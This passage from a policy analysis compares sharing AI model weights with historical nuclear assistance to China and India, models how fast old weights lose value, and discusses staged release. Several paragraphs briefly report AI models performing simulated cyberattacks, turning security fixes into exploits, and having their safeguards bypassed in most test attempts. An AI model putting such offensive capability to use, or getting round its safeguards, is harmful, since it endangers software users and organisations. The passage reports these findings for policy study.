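A supplier could also give Japan the plaintext weights of an older model, whose dangers are better known, and lease it the newest one. In a cutoff, Japan would then lose only the newest model's advantage over the older one, and the supplier could still revoke the model it worries about most. In June, the Anthropic models that Commerce left alone were the older ones.

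## What states kept after nuclear suppliers withdrew

Nuclear suppliers have also had to decide what to hand over for good, and some have regretted their decisions since the 1950s. The Soviet Union helped China develop an atomic bomb but withdrew before China had one. Canada and the United States helped India run a reactor for peaceful research, and India used the reactor's plutonium in a nuclear explosion. What each recipient kept after its suppliers withdrew depended on the kind of help it had received.

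### The Soviet promise to China

There are two main ways to get the explosive material for an atomic bomb. One is to enrich uranium by raising the share of its lighter form, uranium-235, from 0.7 per cent to around 90 per cent. The other is to make plutonium in a reactor and separate it chemically from the used fuel. Both need large plants, and the bomb also needs a design that squeezes the material together quickly and evenly.

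*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reconstructs the Soviet role in China's nuclear programme from archives and interviews. In 1954, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered China a small research reactor but no help with weapons. He changed his mind in 1957, after Mao Zedong backed him against rivals in Moscow. On 15 October that year, the two countries signed a defence technology agreement in which the Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, enrichment equipment, uranium hexafluoride (the gas that an enrichment plant processes) and help with missiles.

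Much of this aid arrived. In December 1957, two trains brought R-2 missiles, and 103 Soviet specialists came to teach Chinese soldiers how to use them. The research reactor was running by mid-1958. According to a former head of China's Institute of Physics, the number of nuclear physicists at the institute grew from about 60 to 6,000 in the two and a half years that a team of Soviet scientists spent there. Soviet weapons designers also came to explain how an atomic bomb works.

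But the Soviet Union kept its best technology to itself. Its army had already retired the R-2, and its weapons designers could discuss only a bomb from 1951. Zhang (2017) writes in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* that the enrichment equipment was also second-hand.

### The refusal and the withdrawal

Relations soured in 1958. China shelled an island held by Taiwan without consulting Moscow, then took months to hand over a captured American missile, which arrived without a crucial sensor. Shen and Xia think these incidents turned Khrushchev against the agreement. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) puts more weight on Khrushchev's alarm at Mao's willingness to accept a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. This probably played a part, but Mao had publicly expressed that willingness in Moscow in November 1957, and Soviet aid continued smoothly well into 1958.

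In its *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (20 June 1959), the Soviet Central Committee refused to send the model bomb and its technical data, citing the test-ban talks in Geneva. According to a Russian account that Shen and Xia cite, the model had already been in sealed railway wagons for about six months. The Committee also promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp. Mao wanted China to have its own weapons, and this promise was like offering hosted access to a model instead of possession of its weights.

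China took the refusal as a warning. According to Zhang, the ministry in charge sped up construction of the enrichment plant at Lanzhou so that its staff could learn as much as possible before the Soviet experts left. Workers finished the main building on 18 December 1959 and installed the first machines nine days later. By 23 August 1960, every Soviet nuclear specialist had gone home, taking important blueprints with them. Chinese teams pieced together shredded Soviet documents, according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*.

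Only nine of the 30 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had agreed to support were complete that September. Even so, Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal to supply the model bomb a "blunder". He thought it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow with no leverage over it.

### What China had to work out alone

The parts of the programme were at very different stages when the specialists left:

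| Goal | What China had in August 1960 | First success | Months after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range missile | Sample missiles, manuals and trained crews | Launch, November 1960 | Under 3 |
| Bomb-grade uranium | A largely built enrichment plant | Production, January 1964 | 41 |
| Atomic bomb | Lectures on the 1951 design | Test, October 1964 | 50 |
| Plutonium | A reactor's foundations | Reactor start-up, October 1966 | 74 |
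| Hydrogen bomb | Probably part of a design for a different bomb | Test, December 1966 | 76 |

China generally succeeded sooner where the Soviet Union had delivered more. The plutonium figure exaggerates this pattern, because China stopped work on the reactor to concentrate on uranium. According to *Selections From 'China Today'* (JPRS, 1988), a US government translation of China's official history, China chose uranium because the enrichment plant was much closer to completion.

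Even the Lanzhou plant needed over three more years of work. It had thousands of pieces of equipment and kilometres of pipe, and nobody on the Chinese side had run such a plant before. It also had no uranium hexafluoride, because the Soviet Union never sent the promised supply. Chinese chemists made their own in a pilot workshop with two stoves. Zhang reports that they had produced 18.5 tons by October 1963, enough to start the plant.

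The bomb's designers spent more than a year on repeated calculations and tested explosives on a borrowed army firing range. The enriched uranium arrived in time for them to test a bomb on 16 October 1964. China had code-named the project 596 after the date of the Soviet refusal, June 1959.

China's hydrogen bomb program shows that trained scientists can solve hard design problems without their teachers. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) describes how a Chinese team spent about a year on an incomplete Soviet design, known as the layer cake, before concluding that it was a dead end. Colleagues then searched two decades of the New York Times and Pravda for clues, but found only a sentence that mentioned a "brilliant idea" of the American physicist Edward Teller without explaining it. They eventually worked out the principle themselves and tested it successfully 26 months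 after China's first atomic bomb test, a shorter gap than any other nuclear power had managed.

### How long the withdrawal delayed China

Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably, but that China couldn't have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet help. They don't estimate the length of the delay. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports Soviet claims that the aid had saved China at least 15 years, but rejects them and argues that the aid hindered China in the long run.

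*Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019), by contrast, leans toward crediting Soviet help. It draws on letters in which the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project urged Moscow to export more nuclear technology to China, and on recollections by Soviet specialists who thought they had finished nearly everything before they left. Neither country's account is neutral, because Chinese official histories celebrate self-reliance and Soviet veterans had reason to want credit for China's bomb.

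A delay of one to three years from the Soviet withdrawal seems plausible, though nobody can know how fast China would have gone with Soviet help. A 1958 agreement set 1959 or 1960 as the target for completing the industrial projects, and Lanzhou first produced bomb-grade uranium in January 1964, at least three years late. Some of that delay had other causes, since China was going through a famine and an economic collapse, and the original schedule was probably too optimistic. In July 1959, after the Soviet refusal, Premier Zhou Enlai announced a plan to build the bomb in eight years, and China built it in just over five.

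### Atoms for Peace and the CIRUS reactor

Unlike the Soviet Union, which knew from 1957 that it was helping to build a weapon, Western suppliers mostly believed, or hoped, that they weren't. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States declassified much research, including methods for separating plutonium from used fuel. It also trained foreign scientists, among them over a thousand Indians by the mid-1970s.

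Canada supplied India with a research reactor near Mumbai, which started up in 1960. The United States agreed in 1956 to provide the reactor's heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. According to CNDP (2022), an Indian disarmament coalition, the reactor was first called CIR, for Canada India Reactor, and the "US" in its later name, CIRUS, was added for the American heavy water.

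The conditions were weak. India promised Canada that the reactor and its products would be "employed for peaceful purposes only" (quoted in Abraham and Ramana), and made a similar promise about the American heavy water. But the agreement with Canada included few safeguards, and neither promise specified whether an explosion could be peaceful.

As early as May 1964, the State Department concluded that India could start developing nuclear weapons if it chose to, partly because it was changing the reactor's fuel so often (Business Insider's *US report says India was in a position to develop nuclear weapons* describes the declassified report). Fuel removed after a short time in a reactor yields plutonium better suited to bombs. In November 1970, the United States told India that using the plutonium for explosives would break their agreements. Firstpost reports that Indian officials denied any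 plan for weapons but claimed broad freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions for future sales. In 1978, the US Congress barred most nuclear exports to countries without international inspections at all their nuclear sites.

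These measures made it harder for India and others to buy more nuclear technology, but they didn't take back what India had. CIRUS ran until 2010, according to the National Security Archive. Canadian engineers had been helping India build a power reactor in Rajasthan. India finished it without them, and it entered service in 1981. In 1985, India started a larger research reactor, Dhruva, which it had built itself. The loss of Canadian help caused long delays, but by then India had enough trained engineers to carry on.

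### The fuel for Tarapur

By contrast, the Tarapur power station, north of Mumbai, needed regular deliveries of slightly enriched uranium, and India couldn't make enough of it. The station's two American reactors began commercial operation in 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply their fuel for 30 years.

The 1978 law put those deliveries in doubt, because India refused to open all its sites to inspectors. India argued that a new American law couldn't override an existing agreement. In 1980, President Jimmy Carter approved another 38 tons of fuel against the advice of the US nuclear regulator, and the Senate let the shipment go ahead by two votes. In 1982, the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. China and Russia later also supplied fuel.

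The United States could withhold each new fuel shipment, which gave it leverage it never had over the training of Indian scientists. But a cutoff would have hurt electricity customers and made the United States look unreliable, and India's explosives work, which relied on CIRUS, would have continued. The United States lost most of this leverage once other countries were willing to sell the fuel.

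### Whether assistance leads to weapons

Famous cases can mislead, because many countries received nuclear help and never tried to build a bomb. Political scientists have therefore compared many countries year by year. They estimate how assistance changed a country's chance of starting a weapons programme or acquiring a bomb, after allowing for differences such as wealth and conflicts with neighbours.

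In a 2009 study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1945 and 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that civilian cooperation trains people and makes a bomb look cheaper to build, so leaders are more tempted to build one in a crisis.

Matthew Kroenig focused on sensitive assistance, meaning help with bomb design, bomb-grade material, or plants that produce such material. He found that countries receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but found no comparable effect from ordinary civilian cooperation. In his view, a recipient can skip stages of design and pick up tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn from experts rather than documents.

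The main objection to both studies is that governments may seek more assistance because they already want weapons. Mao, for example, meant to use Soviet help for a bomb from the start, even when the agreements covered only peaceful research. In that case, assistance and weapons would be correlated even if the assistance made no difference, and no dataset can fully capture secret intentions. Counting agreements is also crude, since some matter far more than others. And only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so results about who acquires them rest on very few cases.

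Nicholas Miller's 2017 study found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons between 1954 and 2000. Such a programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but it also attracts scrutiny and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

Kroenig's distinction seems the most useful one for AI. Training foreign engineers is like civilian cooperation, while sharing plaintext weights is closer to sensitive assistance because the weights provide the capability itself. But none of these studies measured whether a supplier could stop a recipient by withdrawing, so they provide little evidence about revocation.

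### How nuclear help compares with weights

Japan could receive four kinds of help from the supplier of a shared AI model, each with a nuclear counterpart:

| Nuclear example | AI counterpart | What happens when the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear protection | Hosted access | It ends |
| Tarapur's fuel | More chips and newer models | Deliveries end unless someone else steps in |
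| CIRUS | Plaintext weights on chips Japan owns | It keeps working |
| China's trained physicists | Engineers who can train a model | They stay and can teach others |

The clearest difference is how much work remains after the supplier leaves. China had a largely built enrichment plant and still needed 41 months to produce bomb-grade uranium. If Japan had the illustrative model's weights and one suitable eight-GPU server, which would cost about $400,000, it could run the model the same day. Free software already does most of what Japanese engineers would otherwise need to learn to do. Serving millions of people would take more skill and many more chips, but Japan wouldn't have to rediscover anything the supplier had kept secret. The supplier would also have no equivalent of the missing uranium hexafluoride to slow Japan down.

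Weights are also easier to pass on than a nuclear weapons capability because they can be copied. China is widely reported to have given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, about two decades after its own first test, but Pakistan still had to build plants to make the fissile material. Japan could send the illustrative model to another country in 13 minutes, and that country would need only chips to run it.

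Over a longer period, the comparison is less favourable to the recipient of weights. Soviet teaching helped create a scientific community that went on to build a hydrogen bomb by itself. A state that received only a weights file would get a complete capability at once, but it wouldn't learn from the file how to train the next model and might not be able to improve much on the one it had. This difference could narrow if the model were good enough to help the state's own researchers.

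A chip embargo would work more slowly than a fuel embargo like the one on Tarapur, because Japan could keep running the model for years on chips it already owned. But it might be harder to get around, because India could turn to France for fuel, while advanced AI chips have few alternative suppliers. Withholding newer models gives less leverage than either embargo because, unlike the June 2026 suspension, it takes away nothing the recipient already uses.

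Nuclear programmes are also much easier to see. An American satellite photographed the CIRUS site in 1966, and intelligence analysts could draw conclusions from the reactor's fuel changes years before the 1974 explosion. A satellite might show that Japan had a large data centre, but not which model was running there or whether Japan was using it in ways it had promised not to.

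## How fast old weights lose their value

Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but an AI model can fall behind its rivals within months. This may partly make up for the members' inability to revoke a model once it has been decrypted. Suppose Japan leaves the joint project and keeps a plaintext copy of the illustrative model. The other members can't get the file back, but they can refuse to give Japan later versions. If models improve quickly, Japan's copy will soon be much worse than what the others use. The members would then have less need to revoke it, and Japan would have a good reason to stay.

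### A simple model of ageing

Suppose the value of a set of weights halves every h months. With h = 6, half the value remains after 6 months, a quarter after 12 and an eighth after 18. Added up over all future months, the copy is worth about 1.44 × h months' use of an up-to-date model:

| h | Left after 6 months | After 18 months | After 36 months | Total, in months of up-to-date use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
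| 3 months | 25% | 1.6% | 0.02% | 4.3 |
| 6 months | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 8.7 |
| 24 months | 84% | 59% | 35% | 35 |

If h is 6, Japan gets less than nine months' worth of use from its copy, no matter how long it runs the copy. Three more years in the project would have given it 36 months' worth. If h is 24, the copy gives Japan about 22 months' worth over the same three years, so Japan loses much less by leaving.

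A model has no single h, because the same weights lose value at different speeds in different uses. A bank that trades against rivals with newer models may start losing money with its old one within weeks. A tax office that uses a model to read forms has no such rivals, and the forms don't get harder to read each year. Many uses are mixed. If 70 per cent of a model's value to a hospital comes from routine paperwork and never declines, while the rest halves every six months, the hospital still has 74 per cent of the value after 18 months.

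### How fast the frontier moves

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that had the highest score when they came out between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the models before them, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023.

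Over the later period, a new model took the lead every 53 days on average. GPT-4, by contrast, led for almost a year, a record according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A state that had obtained GPT-4's weights at launch would have had a leading model for most of that year.

A year-old model is about 14 points behind on the index, but h also depends on whether those points matter to a particular user, which the index doesn't measure.

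### How far free models trail

It is more useful to compare Japan's copy with models that anyone can download. Once one of those models is as good, the copy gives Japan no advantage over a state that never joined the project.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best open model's lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

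Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR to compare the length of tasks models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two whose questions developers could not have trained on. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimate the lag in hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, includes a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

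| Source | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 | Five fields | About 8 months |

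The estimated lag depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, but its average gap of 8 index points would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. Developers can also tune a model for well-known public tests, so short lags on those tests may understate the real one. All these figures leave out models that companies haven't released, so a supplier may be further ahead than they suggest. Three to eight months is a reasonable range for late 2026, and distillation is one reason the lag is so short.

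### Falling prices and long service

Old weights also lose value because newer models do the same work more cheaply. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the lowest price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. In a recent example from AISI, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

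Not all of this decline hurts the owner of an old model, because better chips make the old model cheaper to run too. Better algorithms make the weights obsolete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithms alone cut the price of answering graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.22 a year. At that rate, the price halves about every seven months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 4 to 19 months. The rate also depends heavily on the task. In an older study, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

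These figures describe the price of replacing the weights, not how useful they are to Japan. If a cheaper model appeared, Japan's copy would sell for less, but it would still process as many tax forms as before.

Suppliers keep some old models running for years, which suggests that the models lose value much more slowly for some customers. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and set October 2026 as the shutdown date for customers' fine-tuned versions. If h were 6 for those customers, the model would have less than 1 per cent of its value left by then. OpenAI would be unlikely to keep these versions available for so long if nobody wanted them, although some customers probably stayed only to avoid the work of switching.

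### Abilities that do not age

Newer models make old weights less valuable when that value depends on what other people have, but they don't reduce what the old weights can do. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so when ten better models exist, because the human body hasn't changed. Better vaccines or stricter checks on laboratory suppliers could reduce the danger, but they take years and are unrelated to the release of newer models.

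In civilian work, the same fact favours the recipient. ORF Middle East, a research institute, argues that open models only need to be good enough for most business tasks, even if the best closed models are better, and that Chinese open models already meet that standard. A ministry with such a model loses little when the supplier withholds the next one.

A model can be far behind the best models and still be dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the open model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, which is also true of many small organisations.

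### Whether patching makes hacking skills fade

Cyberattacks fall between the two cases. A particular attack stops working once the software's maker fixes the flaw it exploits and users install the fix, so a list of flaws that Japan's model found this year would be worth much less next year.

Old weights can lose their value faster if defenders get a strong model first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced that model, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model with similarly strong skills. Attackers who downloaded it therefore faced software that was somewhat safer than it had been in the spring.

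But skill at finding flaws stays useful after any one flaw is fixed, because programmers keep writing new code. A published fix can even help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could attack six successive versions of the Firefox browser by studying fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 of computing each. The model failed against Chrome. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the current rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

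An old model's hacking skills therefore probably lose value against a browser that updates every week, but lose hardly any against a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in years.

### Improving old weights

The simple model also assumes that Japan doesn't improve its copy, but Japanese engineers could fine-tune it on new data, connect it to better software tools or let it compute for longer on each question. Better tools can help a great deal without any change to the weights, as they did on C3 AI's programming tests. AISI also thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, because it didn't tune its test setup for those models.

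The effect on h is easy to estimate if value depends on how many index points a model is behind. At 14 points a year, a halving time of six months means that value halves for every 7 points. If Japan's improvements were worth 4 points a year, its model would fall behind by only 10 points a year and take 8.4 months to lose half its value. (The 4 points are an assumption, and gains from such improvements would probably shrink over time.)

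### Agreements that slow progress

Ageing depends on other people's progress, so an agreement that slows progress also slows ageing. The table uses the same assumptions:

| Frontier progress | Halving time, weights unchanged | Halving time, weights improved by 4 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 6 months | 8.4 months |
| 6 points a year | 14 months | 42 months |
| 4 points a year | 21 months | No ageing |
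| None | No ageing | The old model pulls ahead |

This is a problem for anyone who hopes ageing can substitute for revocation. States would worry most about a stray copy under a treaty that halts the development of more powerful AI, and that treaty would keep the copy at the frontier indefinitely. If the treaty also stopped the release of new open models, no free model would catch up with the copy. The other members couldn't punish Japan by withholding the next model either, because there wouldn't be one. Japan could also break the treaty by secretly training its copy further.

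Under a treaty that slows AI progress without stopping it, old weights would still lose value, but members should plan for that value to take years to halve. They would need enclaves, or another way to keep the weights secret, more than a project advancing at today's pace would.

### Sharing models after a delay

Because weights lose value as they age, one policy is to lease the newest model and hand over each model's plaintext weights after a fixed delay, such as six months. A leak would then expose only an older model, and a state that lost access to the newest model would be left with one that scores about 7 index points lower.

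The right delay is hard to choose because free models are close behind. On Raschka's figures, a general-purpose model more than three months old is no better than one Japan can already download. A shorter delay would give Japan something valuable, but the supplier couldn't take the weights back. The policy makes more sense for a state that won't use Chinese models, since the best American open model is about six months behind. Such a state might also prefer weights from a partner it can ask about training methods.

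A fixed delay is also a poor rule for dangerous abilities. Six months may be long enough for software makers to fix the worst flaws that a model can find, but it doesn't make a model's knowledge of biology any less dangerous. The supplier should test the model for such abilities before handing it over, however old it is.

### Staged release

Staged release replaces the fixed delay with a series of checks. The AI company Thinking Machines sets out such a plan in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A developer first lets a limited group send questions to the model, then opens it to the public under monitoring. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers and give vetted researchers a closer look at the weights. The developer can withdraw access at any point before it publishes the weights, and it publishes them only if the evidence from these stages supports doing so.

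Waiting gives defenders time to prepare, although the model itself gets no weaker. Thinking Machines therefore expects that a model too risky to publish today may become safer to publish later. It also hopes to make dangerous knowledge easier to leave out by removing documents about weapons from the training data. Early results are promising, but the company warns that a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge by itself.

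Before publishing its first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and trained versions that would comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the models were unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a sensible test for one release, but if every developer uses it, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last, and the total risk can grow a lot without anyone deciding that it should. Thinking Machines says that such a finding isn't sufficient, but it hasn't yet specified what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage.

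Commercial pressure can also make the stages very short. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues later got past the published model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own weights closed, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. Testers can find some problems in two weeks, but that is too little time to fix thousands of flaws in other companies' software.

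Caution can also look excessive in hindsight. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse. Few people would worry about that model now, but the delay did little harm, whereas a mistaken release could not have been undone.

A joint project could use the same stages among its members. Japan might start with hosted access, move to a leased copy in its own data centre, and receive plaintext weights only after the members had tested what the model could do without its safeguards. The members would control access until they released the plaintext weights.

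### Continued supply as a reward

The members could also rely on Japan's wish to receive the next model. Each new version would go only to states that had kept their promises, so a state that misused an old model would not receive a newer one.

Free models limit this punishment as well. With h = 6, a model three months behind the frontier is worth 71 per cent as much as the newest one, and a model eight months behind is worth 40 per cent. If Japan were expelled from the project, it could switch to the best free model once that overtook its own copy, so in the long run it would lose 29 to 60 per cent of the value of membership. This is a serious loss for a cyber defence agency that needs the best model available, but it may be too small for the tax office to notice.

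The promise of future models also has to be believable to work as an incentive. After the suspension of June 2026, a government might reasonably expect to lose access at some point even if it followed the rules, and would then have less to lose by breaking them. A supplier therefore has to keep delivering new models through ordinary political disputes.

Even a reliable supplier has little influence over a state that wants to use the model soon. If Japan wanted it for one attack a month from now, a plaintext copy whose value halves every six months would still have about 89 per cent of its value on the day of the attack. The members could stop a leased copy within a week by refusing to renew it, but a plaintext copy would take a year and a half to lose seven eighths of its value.
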